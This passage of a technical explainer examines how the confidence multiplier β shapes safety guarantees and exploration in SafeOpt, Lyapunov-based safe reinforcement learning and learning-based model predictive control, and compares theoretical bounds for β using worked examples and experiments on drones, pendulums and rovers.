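r = ℓ √( ln(1 + m²/β²) ).

For large β this is close to mℓ/β. The table gives the radius in units of the length scale for m = 1, first without noise and then for a measured score of 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

| β | Radius without noise | Radius with noise |
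|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | none |

Raising β from 2 to 10 shortens the noise-free radius by a factor of 4.7. If the algorithm tunes several parameters, the certified region shrinks in every dimension, so its area falls by a factor of 22 with two parameters and its volume falls by a factor of about 2,400 with five. The radius depends only on the ratio m/β, so it stays the same if β doubles and the seed's value is also twice as far above the threshold. If the seed is exactly at the threshold, no points around it can be certified for any β.

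Noise also limits how large β can be. After one noisy measurement, the mean at the seed is 1/1.01 = 0.990 and the standard deviation is 0.0995. The seed's lower bound is therefore 0.990 − 0.0995β, which is negative for any β above about 9.95. The safe set is then empty under the lower-bound rule, so exploration cannot begin even though the engineer knows that the seed is safe.

The original SafeOpt avoids this particular failure because it starts the lower end of the seed's interval at h and never lowers it. It can keep measuring the seed until the band there is narrow enough to certify a neighbour. If every measurement returned 1, the lower bound μ − βσ at the seed would clear the threshold after 5 measurements for β = 20 and after 26 for β = 50. The number of measurements grows roughly as β²λ/m², with β squared as in the theorem. An engineer who uses the lower-bound rule can get the same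 effect by repeating the seed experiment before the algorithm starts, provided the noise is independent between trials.

Fiedler and colleagues likewise warn that the conservative confidence bounds behind most SafeOpt algorithms can prevent exploration altogether. An algorithm that never leaves its seed set satisfies the safety constraint but learns nothing useful, so a report of zero violations means little without a measure of how far the safe set expanded.

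### The quadrotor flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their version on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, which they describe as the first use of safe Bayesian optimization on a real robot. They tuned two numbers, the gains k₁ and k₂ in the control law

u = k₁ · (position error) + k₂ · (velocity),

where u is the pitch angle that the controller requests from the drone's proprietary on-board software. Separate controllers handled the other directions and the heading. In each trial the drone had to move one metre sideways or forwards along a single axis, and the algorithm scored the five seconds of flight by a weighted sum of squared errors, motion and control effort.

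The search grid had 10,000 combinations of gains between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which certainly lead to crashes. The initial controller, with both gains at −0.4, was stable but slow to settle, and lowering the gains further would have made the drone unstable. They measured performance relative to 95% of the initial controller's cost and set the threshold at zero on that scale. They explain that if the threshold had been exactly at the initial controller's performance, the algorithm could not have certified any neighbour as safe. This is the case m = 0 in the radius formula.

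The model used β = 2 and a Matérn kernel with a length scale of 0.05 for both gains. This kernel allows rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. Neighbouring grid points were about 0.14 length scales apart. In the one-measurement example above, β = 10 certifies a radius of 0.10 length scales, which is smaller than this spacing, so the algorithm could not have moved on this grid.

In 30 flights, the algorithm never tried a setting below the threshold. It measured the first few settings close together, near the initial controller, then sampled the safe region more coarsely as it expanded, and finally concentrated on the best area. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with an unstable controller, at the corner of the grid where both gains are 0.1, because the model was most uncertain there. The paper doesn't quantify the improvement in performance, but its plotted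 trajectories show that the initial controller responds poorly to the one-metre step and the optimized one responds quickly and smoothly.

The experiment shows that the method can work on hardware with β = 2, but it is weak evidence about how often the method would fail. The theorem's δ applies to whole runs, and this was only one. A run without violations would be unsurprising even if half of all such runs contained one. Falling below the threshold also differs from crashing, because the threshold was set near the performance of a controller known to be stable.

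The exact settings are also somewhat uncertain. The paper gives the prior standard deviation as 5% and the noise standard deviation as 10% of the initial controller's performance. With these values, one flight would reduce σ at the tested setting by only 11%. With β = 2, the lower-bound rule would then certify that setting only if its measured score exceeded the threshold by about 45% of the initial cost. The initial controller cannot have had such a margin, because the scale starts at 95% of that controller's cost, so the flights probably used a different scaling from the printed one.

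The grid limits the method to a few parameters. At 100 values per parameter, two gains give 10,000 combinations and five would give ten billion. Fiedler and colleagues call this reliance on a discrete search space a main obstacle to using SafeOpt in higher dimensions.

### Several safety constraints

In the quadrotor experiment, one function served as both the performance score and the safety measure. Many applications need to keep them apart. A drone may have to fly fast while also keeping its pitch angle and its distance from a wall within limits, and a fast flight could violate either. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* extended SafeOpt to this case. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to each safety function gᵢ, gives it a threshold hᵢ of its own, and certifies an input only if every lower bound clears its threshold:

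Sₜ = { x ∈ D : lowᵢ,ₜ(x) ≥ hᵢ for every i }.

The performance function needs no threshold in this version. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses the same intersection but computes the lower bounds differently.

Adding a constraint can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it, and it adds another confidence band that can fail. A user who computes the bands separately and wants an overall failure probability of δ has to divide δ among them. The SafeOpt library accepts a separate threshold and Lipschitz constant for each function, but only one β, which can be a constant or a function of time. The multiplier is therefore the same for every constraint and at every input.

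*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, which also handles several safety functions and splits the run into two stages. StageOpt first measures only expanders until the safe set stops growing, then looks for the best input inside it. This avoids comparing the widths of safety and performance intervals that have different units, such as temperature and gripping force. In simulations with one and with three safety functions, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner. Its theorem also allows Gaussian noise, which the original theorem excludes because such noise has no upper limit.

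The same paper describes a clinical application in which StageOpt chose patterns of electrical spinal cord stimulation for a tetraplegic patient practising gripping, over ten weeks and 564 trials. The researchers report that it tried no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations, and after about 400 its patterns scored above the physicians' own best choice. This run was much longer than the drone's, but it involved only one patient, and the claim that the safe region was complete relied on the physicians' judgement rather than an independent test.

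Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tune the tilt of simulated mobile-network antennas while keeping enough users within acceptable signal strength. On a real network, evaluating one setting might take a day. They note that a poor seed set combined with a conservative exploration parameter can confine the algorithm to the region where it began. To avoid this, they find the antenna whose past behaviour correlates best with that of the new antenna and add ten data points from it to the new antenna's model before the first trial. In one example, the algorithm then started with three separate safe regions.

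The borrowed data speed up the early search. Castell Blasco and Bouton say the method keeps its formal safety guarantees, but the theorems assume that every data point is a noisy measurement of the function at hand. Data from another antenna measure a different function, and the difference between the two is not zero-mean noise. Unless β or the noise model allows for that difference, the lower bound near the borrowed points can be too high, and the algorithm would then certify settings that nobody has shown to be safe for the new antenna.

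## Safe exploration with a Lyapunov function

In SafeOpt, every experiment starts afresh, like the drone's separate test flights. Many systems can't be reset this way, so each action begins wherever the previous one left the system. For example, suppose a motor of limited strength balances a rod upright (an inverted pendulum), and the safety rule only requires the rod to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. A rod at 20 degrees that is swinging outwards fast satisfies the rule, but the motor is too weak to stop it from falling. An action is safe only if the system can still recover afterwards, and a threshold on the current measurement can't establish that.

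In control theory, a controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the system back to its target. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, developed an algorithm that stays inside this region while learning how the system moves. Like SafeOpt, it uses a Gaussian process and a confidence multiplier β, but it applies the confidence band to a prediction of the next state.

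### Level sets as certified regions

Let x be the state of the system (for the pendulum, its angle and angular velocity) and u the action (the torque). A policy π picks the action u = π(x), and the dynamics f give the next state f(x, u). The target is x = 0. A Lyapunov function v assigns every state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For mechanical systems, the total energy is often a good candidate. The decrease condition

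v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

means that one step under the policy takes the system downhill on v.

The function v must decrease from every state in a level set V(c) = {x : v(x) ≤ c}, except the target. A decrease from a single state isn't enough, because v may rise again from the next one. If the condition holds throughout V(c), a trajectory that starts there can't leave, since v starts at or below c and falls at every step. If f is Lipschitz continuous, the trajectory also converges to the target, so V(c) lies inside the region of attraction.

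A single state where the decrease condition fails can limit the size of the certified region. Suppose that v(x) = x² and that the condition holds from −0.6 to 1 but fails just below −0.6. The largest level set that qualifies runs from −0.6 to 0.6, so it excludes the states between 0.6 and 1 even though they satisfy the condition. A state with a wide confidence band can therefore prevent certification of states on the opposite side of the target, where the model may be accurate.

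A poorly shaped Lyapunov function v can also leave much of the true safe region uncertified, even if the model of the dynamics is perfect. The 2017 theory assumes that the user already has a Lyapunov function. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) instead train a neural network whose level sets adapt to the shape of the largest safe region, and demonstrate it on a simulated pendulum.

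### Bounding the next step

Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into two parts,

f(x, u) = f₀(x, u) + g(x, u),

where f₀ is a prior model from physics and g is its unknown error. They model g with a Gaussian process, so each state and action has a predicted next state μ(x, u) and a standard deviation σ(x, u). If the state has several dimensions, σ is the sum of their standard deviations. The safety proof assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

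‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖₁ ≤ βσ(x, u)

for every state, action and round at once. The norm on the left adds up the absolute errors in all dimensions.

This band describes the next state, but the decrease condition concerns the value of v there. If v has Lipschitz constant L_v, an error of βσ in the state can change v by at most L_vβσ, so

v(f(x, u)) ≤ v(μ(x, u)) + L_vβσ(x, u).

The algorithm checks whether this upper bound is below v(x), that is, whether the predicted drop in v exceeds L_vβσ. SafeOpt compares a lower bound with a single threshold h, but here the limit v(x) varies with the state. The test can pass with more uncertainty where the policy moves the system strongly towards the target.

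A one-dimensional example shows how much β matters. Let v(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, so that L_v = 2, and suppose the model predicts that the policy takes x to 0.8x. The test is then 0.64x² + 2βσ < x², or

σ < 0.18x² / β.

To meet this limit, the algorithm can measure the same state and action repeatedly. With independent noise of variance λ, the posterior variance after n measurements is about λ/n, so it needs roughly n = λβ² / (0.0324x⁴) measurements. For a noise standard deviation of 0.1 (λ = 0.01), this gives:

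| State x | Limit on σ, β = 2 | Measurements | Limit on σ, β = 20 | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.009 | 124 |
| 0.5 | 0.0225 | 20 | 0.00225 | 1,976 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | about 12,300 | 0.00009 | about 1.2 million |

Multiplying β by ten divides the permitted σ by ten, which requires about a hundred times as much data. Measurements at neighbouring states also help, though less the further away they are.

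### The grid and the target

No computer can check the decrease condition at every point of a continuous space. Berkenkamp and colleagues check it on a grid that has a point within distance τ of every state, and require a slightly larger decrease to cover the gaps:

v(μ(x, π(x))) + L_vβσ(x, π(x)) < v(x) − (L_vL_f(L_π + 1) + L_v)τ.

Here L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. Moving the state by τ changes the action by at most L_πτ, and together these changes move the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ. Multiplying by L_v bounds the resulting change in v at the next state, and the final L_vτ bounds the change in v(x).

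In the one-dimensional example, if the true next state also changes at a rate of 0.8, the margin is (2 × 0.8 + 2)τ = 3.6τ. Even with σ = 0, certifying x = 0.5 requires τ < 0.025, and certifying x = 0.1 requires τ < 0.001. With τ = 0.001 and every coordinate running from −1 to 1, a regular grid needs about 4 million points for a two-dimensional state and about 256 trillion for a four-dimensional one. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adaptive grid spacing for larger systems.

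The test fails close to the target because the predicted drop shrinks with x², while the uncertainty term generally doesn't. If σ = 0.01 everywhere, the example's test fails for |x| below 0.33 with β = 2, and at every state in the interval with β = 20. The grid margin causes a similar failure on its own. Every grid has a point within τ of the target, where v(x) is at most τ² and the right-hand side of the test is negative for any small τ. Since v is never negative, the test can't pass there, however much data is collected.

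The algorithm therefore has to start from a seed set, a small region around the target that an initial policy is already known to stabilize. Berkenkamp and colleagues initialize the confidence intervals so that the initial policy's actions count as meeting the decrease condition there. An earlier version of the method, from *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016), keeps the controller fixed and always includes the seed set in the certified region. With a fixed controller, it is enough to prove that the Lyapunov function decreases along trajectories from outside until they enter the seed set. The known stability inside the seed set carries over to a new policy only if that policy takes the same actions there as the initial one. Otherwise, the engineer must verify the new policy there separately.

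β affects how large the seed set must be. In the example with σ = 0.01, an engineer who uses β = 2 has to know in advance that the system is stable for |x| up to 0.33. With β = 20, the engineer would have to know this for the whole interval, and the algorithm would have nothing left to certify.

### Changing the policy and choosing experiments

A better policy can have a larger region of attraction, so the algorithm also updates the policy as it learns. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that finding the policy and level c that together give the largest certified region is intractable. Their practical version first adjusts the policy by gradient descent on the sum of two terms. One is the predicted long-run cost of control. The other is the upper bound on the next value of v, minus v(x), plus the grid margin. The second term contains βσ, so a larger β pushes the policy towards actions whose outcomes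 the model can already predict well.

The algorithm then freezes the policy and finds the largest c for which every grid state in V(c) passes the test. Because the algorithm certifies the policy only after optimizing it, a failed optimization can't invalidate the certificate. If the certified region shrinks, the user can return to the previous policy.

To learn anything new, the algorithm also has to try actions that the policy wouldn't take. Such an action may increase v for one step, as long as the system lands inside the certified region, because the policy can bring it back from there. The permitted experiments are therefore the pairs of a state x in V(c) and an action u with

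v(μ(x, u)) + L_vβσ(x, u) ≤ c.

Among these, the algorithm picks the pair whose next value of v has the widest confidence interval. It then uses the current policy to drive the system to that state, tries the action and adds the result to the data.

Suppose, in the one-dimensional example, that the algorithm has certified the states from −0.5 to 0.5, so c = 0.25. At x = 0.3 it considers an action with a predicted next state of 0.4 and σ = 0.02. The action would move the system away from the target and raise v from 0.09 to a predicted 0.16. With β = 2 the upper bound on v is 0.24, which is below c, so the algorithm may try the action. With β = 3 the bound is 0.28, which is above c, so it may not. β therefore limits both the certified region and the actions the algorithm may try within it.

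The selection rule assumes that the system can reach any state in the certified region, but a real machine often can't. For instance, a pendulum can't rest at an arbitrary angle before each experiment unless the motor can hold it there.

### The guarantee

The theorem assumes that the true dynamics are deterministic and Lipschitz continuous, that the policies are Lipschitz continuous and that the user has suitable constants for both. The user also needs a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that stabilizes the seed set. The algorithm must observe the full state, with measurement noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. As in SafeOpt, the unknown function, here the model error g, must have an RKHS norm of at most B, and β must follow the formula from a confidence theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then hold in every round:

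- The certified region V(c) lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
- No experiment that the algorithm selects takes the system out of that region.

The theorem also guarantees that, after finitely many measurements, the algorithm will have certified everything that an oracle could certify if it knew the next value of v to within ε at each permitted experiment. As in SafeOpt, the bound on the number of measurements grows with β²γ/ε² and with the number of reachable grid points. The printed bound also divides by L_v². This looks like a slip, because the confidence intervals for v get wider as L_v increases, so a steeper Lyapunov function should require more data.

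The two safety statements require a valid confidence band, which Berkenkamp and colleagues note could come from any well-calibrated statistical model. Only the guarantee of progress needs the Gaussian process. Their practical algorithm lacks that guarantee because it doesn't solve the ideal policy problem and uses the model's bounds directly instead of the Lipschitz-based expansion in the proof.

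Deterministic dynamics are a strong assumption for a machine outdoors. A gust of wind could change the next state even if f were known exactly, and the decrease test does not account for that. Measurement noise, by contrast, affects only what the algorithm learns about f.

### The pendulum simulation

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum. The motor's torque was limited, so the pendulum would always fall once it tilted beyond a certain angle. They deliberately used an inaccurate prior model f₀, which was linear, assumed too small a mass and ignored friction. The best policy for this model applied too little torque to the real pendulum, performed poorly and had a small region of attraction.

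They replaced it with a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. They used an estimate of the total future cost from each state as the Lyapunov function. If all costs away from the target are positive, this value falls with every step towards the target in the ideal case. The Gaussian process combined a linear kernel with a Matérn kernel to capture the errors of the prior model.

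After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial safe set and still lay inside the true region of attraction, which the researchers could compute because they had simulated the system. The optimized policy controlled the pendulum much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. The paper plots the region's growth but does not report its area.

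The researchers fix β = 2 "to enable more data-efficient learning" instead of using the β from their theorem, whose confidence intervals they call conservative. They say this gives a high-probability decrease condition for each state separately instead of jointly over the state space. But the certificate for V(c) requires the condition to hold at every state in V(c) at once, which is less likely than the condition holding at any single state.

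A failure at one state won't necessarily make the pendulum fall. If v rises there but the next state is still in V(c), the policy may recover. A failure across a whole area would be more dangerous, and could easily happen if the kernel is wrong, because errors at neighbouring states tend to occur together. Like the single drone run, this simulation can't show how often β = 2 would lead to either kind of failure.

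### Two ways to loosen the test

Berkenkamp and colleagues also departed from the theory in their simulation by replacing the global Lipschitz constant of v with local ones. They say this greatly speeds up exploration without affecting the guarantees. In the one-dimensional example, v(x) = x² has slope 2 at the edge of the interval, but only 0.2 at x = 0.1. Using the global constant L_v = 2 means bounding the effect of an error near the target as if it occurred at the edge.

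The exact calculation is simple here. If the next state lies within βσ of 0.8x, the largest possible value of v there is (0.8|x| + βσ)². This is below x² whenever

σ < 0.2|x| / β.

The limit now shrinks in proportion to |x| instead of x². The next table compares the two changes, with β = 20 standing in for a large theoretical value.

| State x | β = 20, global | β = 20, local | β = 2, global | β = 2, local |
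|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.00225 | 0.005 | 0.0225 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.00009 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |

Lowering β from 20 to 2 raises the limit on σ tenfold everywhere. Switching to local constants barely changes the limit at x = 1, but raises it by a factor of 2.2 at x = 0.5 and 11 at x = 0.1. At the noise level used above, certifying x = 0.1 takes about 12,300 measurements if we only lower β, about 10,000 if we only switch to local constants, and about 100 if we do both.

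Local constants remove slack from an inequality, and the guarantee survives as long as each constant covers every next state that the confidence band allows. Lowering β changes the guarantee, because the theorem no longer guarantees that the band holds everywhere with probability 1 − δ. An engineer should therefore use local constants first and lower β only if exploration is still too slow. For the pendulum experiment, the paper reports only the run with both changes, so the effect of the local constants alone is unknown.

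The 2016 version already used this local scaling. It works in continuous time, where the rate of change of v is the slope of v times the rate of change of the state. For a one-dimensional state, Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore multiply σ(x) by the slope of v at x. A Lipschitz constant appears only in the grid margin. The later discrete-time version uses the global constant L_v because a whole step can carry the system to a place where v has a different slope.

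Even with local constants, the limit on σ is zero at the target, so the test can hold all the way to the target only if the model's uncertainty also vanishes there. The 2016 paper assumes that the target is an equilibrium, meaning that the true system stays there once it arrives. A purely linear kernel can build this assumption into the model, because it makes the standard deviation proportional to the distance from the target, σ(x) = s|x|. The local test then reduces to βs < 0.2, which doesn't depend on x. With the global constant, the test would still fail near the target, because s|x| exceeds 0.18x²/β when |x| is small enough. A Matérn component like the one in the pendulum model adds uncertainty that doesn't vanish at the target, so the seed set is still needed.

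### Return paths in grids and in plans

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) also checks for recovery, but without a Lyapunov function. It considers a finite set of states with known transitions and an unknown safety score for each state. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a state only if the state's score is safe, the agent can reach it safely and a safe path leads back. The algorithm was tested with a simulated rover on terrain data from Mars, where a rover can pass every slope test on its way down into a crater and then be unable to climb out. A version without the return check soon got stuck, while the full algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move.

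The rover experiment also used β = 2 instead of the theoretical value. Turchetta and colleagues explain that they aimed for safety at each iteration because a joint guarantee over many steps would make the rover too conservative. Their band multiplies the standard deviation by √β, so β = 2, taken literally, puts the lower bound only 1.41 standard deviations below the mean. In the Bayesian interpretation, the chance that a single state's score lies below that bound is about 8%, compared with 2.3% at two standard deviations.

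Planning a longer path makes the agent's position more uncertain when the dynamics are unknown, but not in SafeMDP, where the transitions are known. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true state, and the last ellipsoid has to fit inside a region where a backup controller is known to be safe. If the planner can't find such a path, the system follows the previous plan and then hands over to the backup controller.

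β enters every step of this calculation. Each new ellipsoid must cover the model error βσ at its centre as well as the uncertainty carried over from the step before. In a simplified one-dimensional version, let existing uncertainty grow by 20% per step and let each step add βσ with σ = 0.01. With β = 2, the radius is 0.02 after one step and 0.15 after five. With β = 20, it is 0.20 after one step, already more than β = 2 gives after five, and reaches 1.49 after five. A safe region with a radius of 0.2 could accommodate the five-step plan with β = 2, but with β = 20 it would barely accommodate a single step.

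Koller and colleagues fixed β = 2 in their pendulum simulations, citing the 2017 work, and compared planning horizons of one to five steps. With a single step, the algorithm could only just leave the safe region and soon stopped gaining much information. Four steps worked best. With five, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was too large for effective exploration until the model had enough data. A larger β would presumably have shortened the best horizon.

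The longer version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), adds a simulated cart with a pole on top and keeps β = 2. It also distinguishes limiting the probability of a collision at each time step, as many predictive controllers do, from limiting the probability of any violation over the whole operating time. With only a per-step limit, the total risk can grow as the system runs. The paper's theorem limits the probability over the whole operating time, provided that β is large enough for the bands to hold jointly. The experiments don't establish that β = 2 is large enough.

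## Where the theoretical multiplier comes from and why it is large

The drone and pendulum experiments used β = 2, but the theorems behind the two methods set β with a formula. The original SafeOpt theorem uses a 2010 formula, which gives a multiplier of more than 1,000 on a small test problem with 50 measurements. Newer formulas give multipliers between 4 and 7 on the same problem.

### Two sources of error

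The posterior mean at an input x can be wrong because the measurements cover only some inputs and because they are noisy. Let w = (K + λI)⁻¹kₙ(x) be the weights of the measurements in the posterior mean, so that μ(x) = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ. Since yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, the error splits into

f(x) − μ(x) = [ f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ) ] − Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ.

The bracketed expression is the error that would remain if the same weights were applied to noise-free measurements. The last sum is the error that the noise adds.

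By the reproducing property, the bracket equals the inner product of f with the function r = k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢk(·, xᵢ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to ‖f‖ · ‖r‖. Multiplying out the norm gives

‖r‖² = σ²(x) − λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²),

so ‖r‖ is at most σ(x), and the error from limited data is at most Bσ(x).

In their 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues apply the same inequality to the noise and get

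|Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ| ≤ σ(x) · N, where N = √( εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε / λ ).

N depends on the noise and on the measured inputs, but not on x. Together, the two limits give |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (B + N)σ(x) at every input, so any upper limit on N yields a single β that is valid over the whole space. Srinivas and colleagues reach the same form in one step by applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the whole error, using a norm that changes with the data but not with x.

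Using one number for every input makes the noise allowance too generous far from the data. In the running example with one measurement at x = 0 (s = ℓ = 1, λ = 0.01), suppose the measurement is off by 0.1. Then N = 0.995, and the inequality compares with the true effect as follows:

| Input x | Actual shift in μ(x) | Allowance σ(x) · N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.476 |
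| 3 | 0.001 | 0.995 |

The allowance is exact at the measured input. At x = 3, the noise hardly affects the prediction, but σ is large because of the missing data. Multiplying σ by N treats that uncertainty as if noise had caused it.

Fiedler and colleagues also prove a bound that avoids this. Its noise term is

R · ‖w‖ · √( n + 2√(n ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

where R measures the size of the noise and the weights w depend on x, so the term vanishes far from the data. But the proof requires inputs that do not depend on earlier noise, and SafeOpt picks each input in response to earlier measurements. When the user repeats a measurement, the term also levels off near R instead of shrinking towards zero. After 100 measurements at one input (R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01), it still allows an error of 0.12, while the best single-multiplier formula below allows 0.04.

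### Limiting the noise term

The noise is random, so a theorem can bound N only with high probability. Theorems usually assume that the noise ε is sub-Gaussian with constant R, meaning that, given everything that happened before, the expected value of exp(aε) is at most exp(a²R²/2) for every real number a. Zero-mean noise satisfies this if it is Gaussian with standard deviation R or if it always stays between −R and R.

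The eigenvalues of K(K + λI)⁻¹ lie between 0 and 1, so N is at most ‖ε‖/√λ, which grows like the square root of the number of measurements. This bound is crude because it uses only the total amount of noise, and most of that noise adds little to N. An eigenvalue is close to 1 if the pattern of its eigenvector across the measurements looks like plausible variation in f, and close to 0 if the pattern is so jagged that the model averages it out. For independent noise with variance R², the average of N² is R²/λ times the sum of these eigenvalues, and that sum is at most ln det(I + K/λ).

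This logarithm is twice the information that the measurements carry about f. For a set of measured inputs with kernel matrix K, Srinivas and colleagues define

information = ½ ln det(I + K/λ),

and the information gain γₜ is the largest value of this over all sets of t inputs. They also show that each new measurement adds ½ ln(1 + σ²/λ), where σ is the standard deviation at that input just before the measurement. In the running example, the first measurement at the seed adds 2.31, the second at the same input adds 0.34 and the third adds 0.20. Repetition teaches the model little, so it raises the limit on N only slightly.

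The limit has to hold in every round, even though the algorithm's choices depend on past noise. A technique called the method of mixtures achieves this. Pick any fixed function g and compute

M_g = exp( Σₛ [ g(xₛ)εₛ/R − g(xₛ)²/2 ] ),

where the sum runs over the rounds so far. This quantity starts at 1, and by the sub-Gaussian assumption its expected value cannot rise from one round to the next, whatever rule selects the inputs. The average of M_g over random functions g has the same property. If g comes from a Gaussian process with kernel k/λ, the average works out to

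M = exp( εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε / (2R²) ) / √det(I + K/λ).

A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and never rises in expectation has a probability of at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and in all rounds at once,

εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε ≤ R² [ ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ].

*On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves a closely related inequality. They explain that an older result for finitely many features does not carry over to common kernels, because its bound grows with the number of features and these kernels have infinitely many. Their proof averages over random sequences as well as random functions.

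### Four bounds in one notation

In the notation used here, with B as a limit on the norm itself and a kernel whose prior variance is at most 1, the 2010 bound of Srinivas and colleagues is

β = √( 2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ) ).

The constant 300 and the cubed logarithm appear in the original theorem, which assumes that the noise never exceeds a known limit and that the user sets λ to the square of that limit.

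Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced this with

β = B + R √( 2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ),

where the band in round t uses the t − 1 measurements made so far. They report that their band is narrower by a factor of roughly ln^(3/2) t. Fiedler and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on SafeOpt, call this the bound that analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms use most often, and state that it requires λ of at least 1. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) appeared in the same year. It calls the 2010 bound "quite loose" and proves a bound in which λ need not equal the noise variance.

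An older result is tighter. From Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2013, Fiedler and colleagues derive

β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

which is what the argument above gives when Bσ(x) and the noise allowance are added together. It needs no γ, because K contains the inputs that the algorithm actually measured. Machine learning researchers rarely used the result, and *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) later rediscovered it.

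The 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues also starts from Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof and leaves out the last step, which replaces the measured inputs with the worst possible ones. It gives

β = B + R √( ln det(K + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ) ), where λ̄ is the larger of 1 and λ.

This formula lacks the factor 1/√λ, although the factor appears in the first step of the paper's proof. Omitting it only makes β larger than necessary when λ ≥ 1, but makes β too small when λ < 1. The 2024 paper includes the factor, and for λ < 1 its formula is identical to the one from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis.

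A user can compute the last two formulas only after taking the measurements, so the formulas don't give the width of the band in advance. SafeOpt can still use them because it can recompute β in every round, as the variant Real-β-SafeOpt does.

### The values on one test problem

Fiedler and colleagues tested their 2021 bound on functions whose norm they knew. They generated 50 random functions of norm 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, using a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.2. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 measurements with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. They set B = 2, R = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, and obtained these average multipliers:

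| Failure probability δ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential kernel | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.67 | 4.88 |
| Matérn kernel | 4.33 | 4.57 | 4.78 | 4.98 |

Making δ a thousand times smaller raises β by only about 0.7, so a user gains little by accepting a higher failure probability.

The value 4.45 implies that ln det(K + I) is about 14.8, which means that γ is at least 7.4 for λ = 1. With γ = 7.4, t = 50 and δ = 0.01, the formulas give:

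| Bound | β |
|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, as stated | about 1,170 |
| Srinivas and colleagues, as their proof requires | about 115 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | about 4.6 |
| Fiedler and colleagues (2021), as printed | 4.45 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori, with λ = 0.5 | between 5.5 and 6.4 |

The last entry is a range because the paper does not report ln det(I + 2K), which must lie between 14.8 and twice that. The 2010 theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since Gaussian noise is unbounded.

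A multiplier of β = 1,170 is too large for any practical experiment. By the earlier formula for one noise-free measurement with a margin of 1, the certified radius is 0.0009 length scales, compared with 0.22 for β = 4.45. With noise of variance 0.01, the algorithm would have to repeat the seed experiment about 13,700 times before the lower bound there exceeded the threshold.

The small differences among the newer values mean less than they seem to, because σ also depends on λ. For 50 measurements at a single input, with the same B, R and δ, the formula from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis gives β = 3.8 when λ = 1, and the band extends 0.53 to either side of the mean. When λ = 0.25, the true noise variance, β rises to 5.8 but σ falls by half, so the band extends only 0.41. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between 5 and 1,170.

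### Why the 2010 value is so large

Most of the excess comes from loose constants. Srinivas and colleagues say they did not optimize the constants in their bounds on regret, the total shortfall from the best possible score. At the key step, their proof needs only 144γ ln(t²/δ) under the square root, but the theorem uses the larger 300γ ln³(t/δ). This simplification alone raises β from about 115 to about 1,170.

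Most of the remaining factor of 25 comes from how the proof handles noise. In each round, the proof applies a general inequality for sums of bounded random steps, and it then adds up the failure probabilities over all rounds. The method of mixtures covers all rounds with a single inequality that fits this sum much better.

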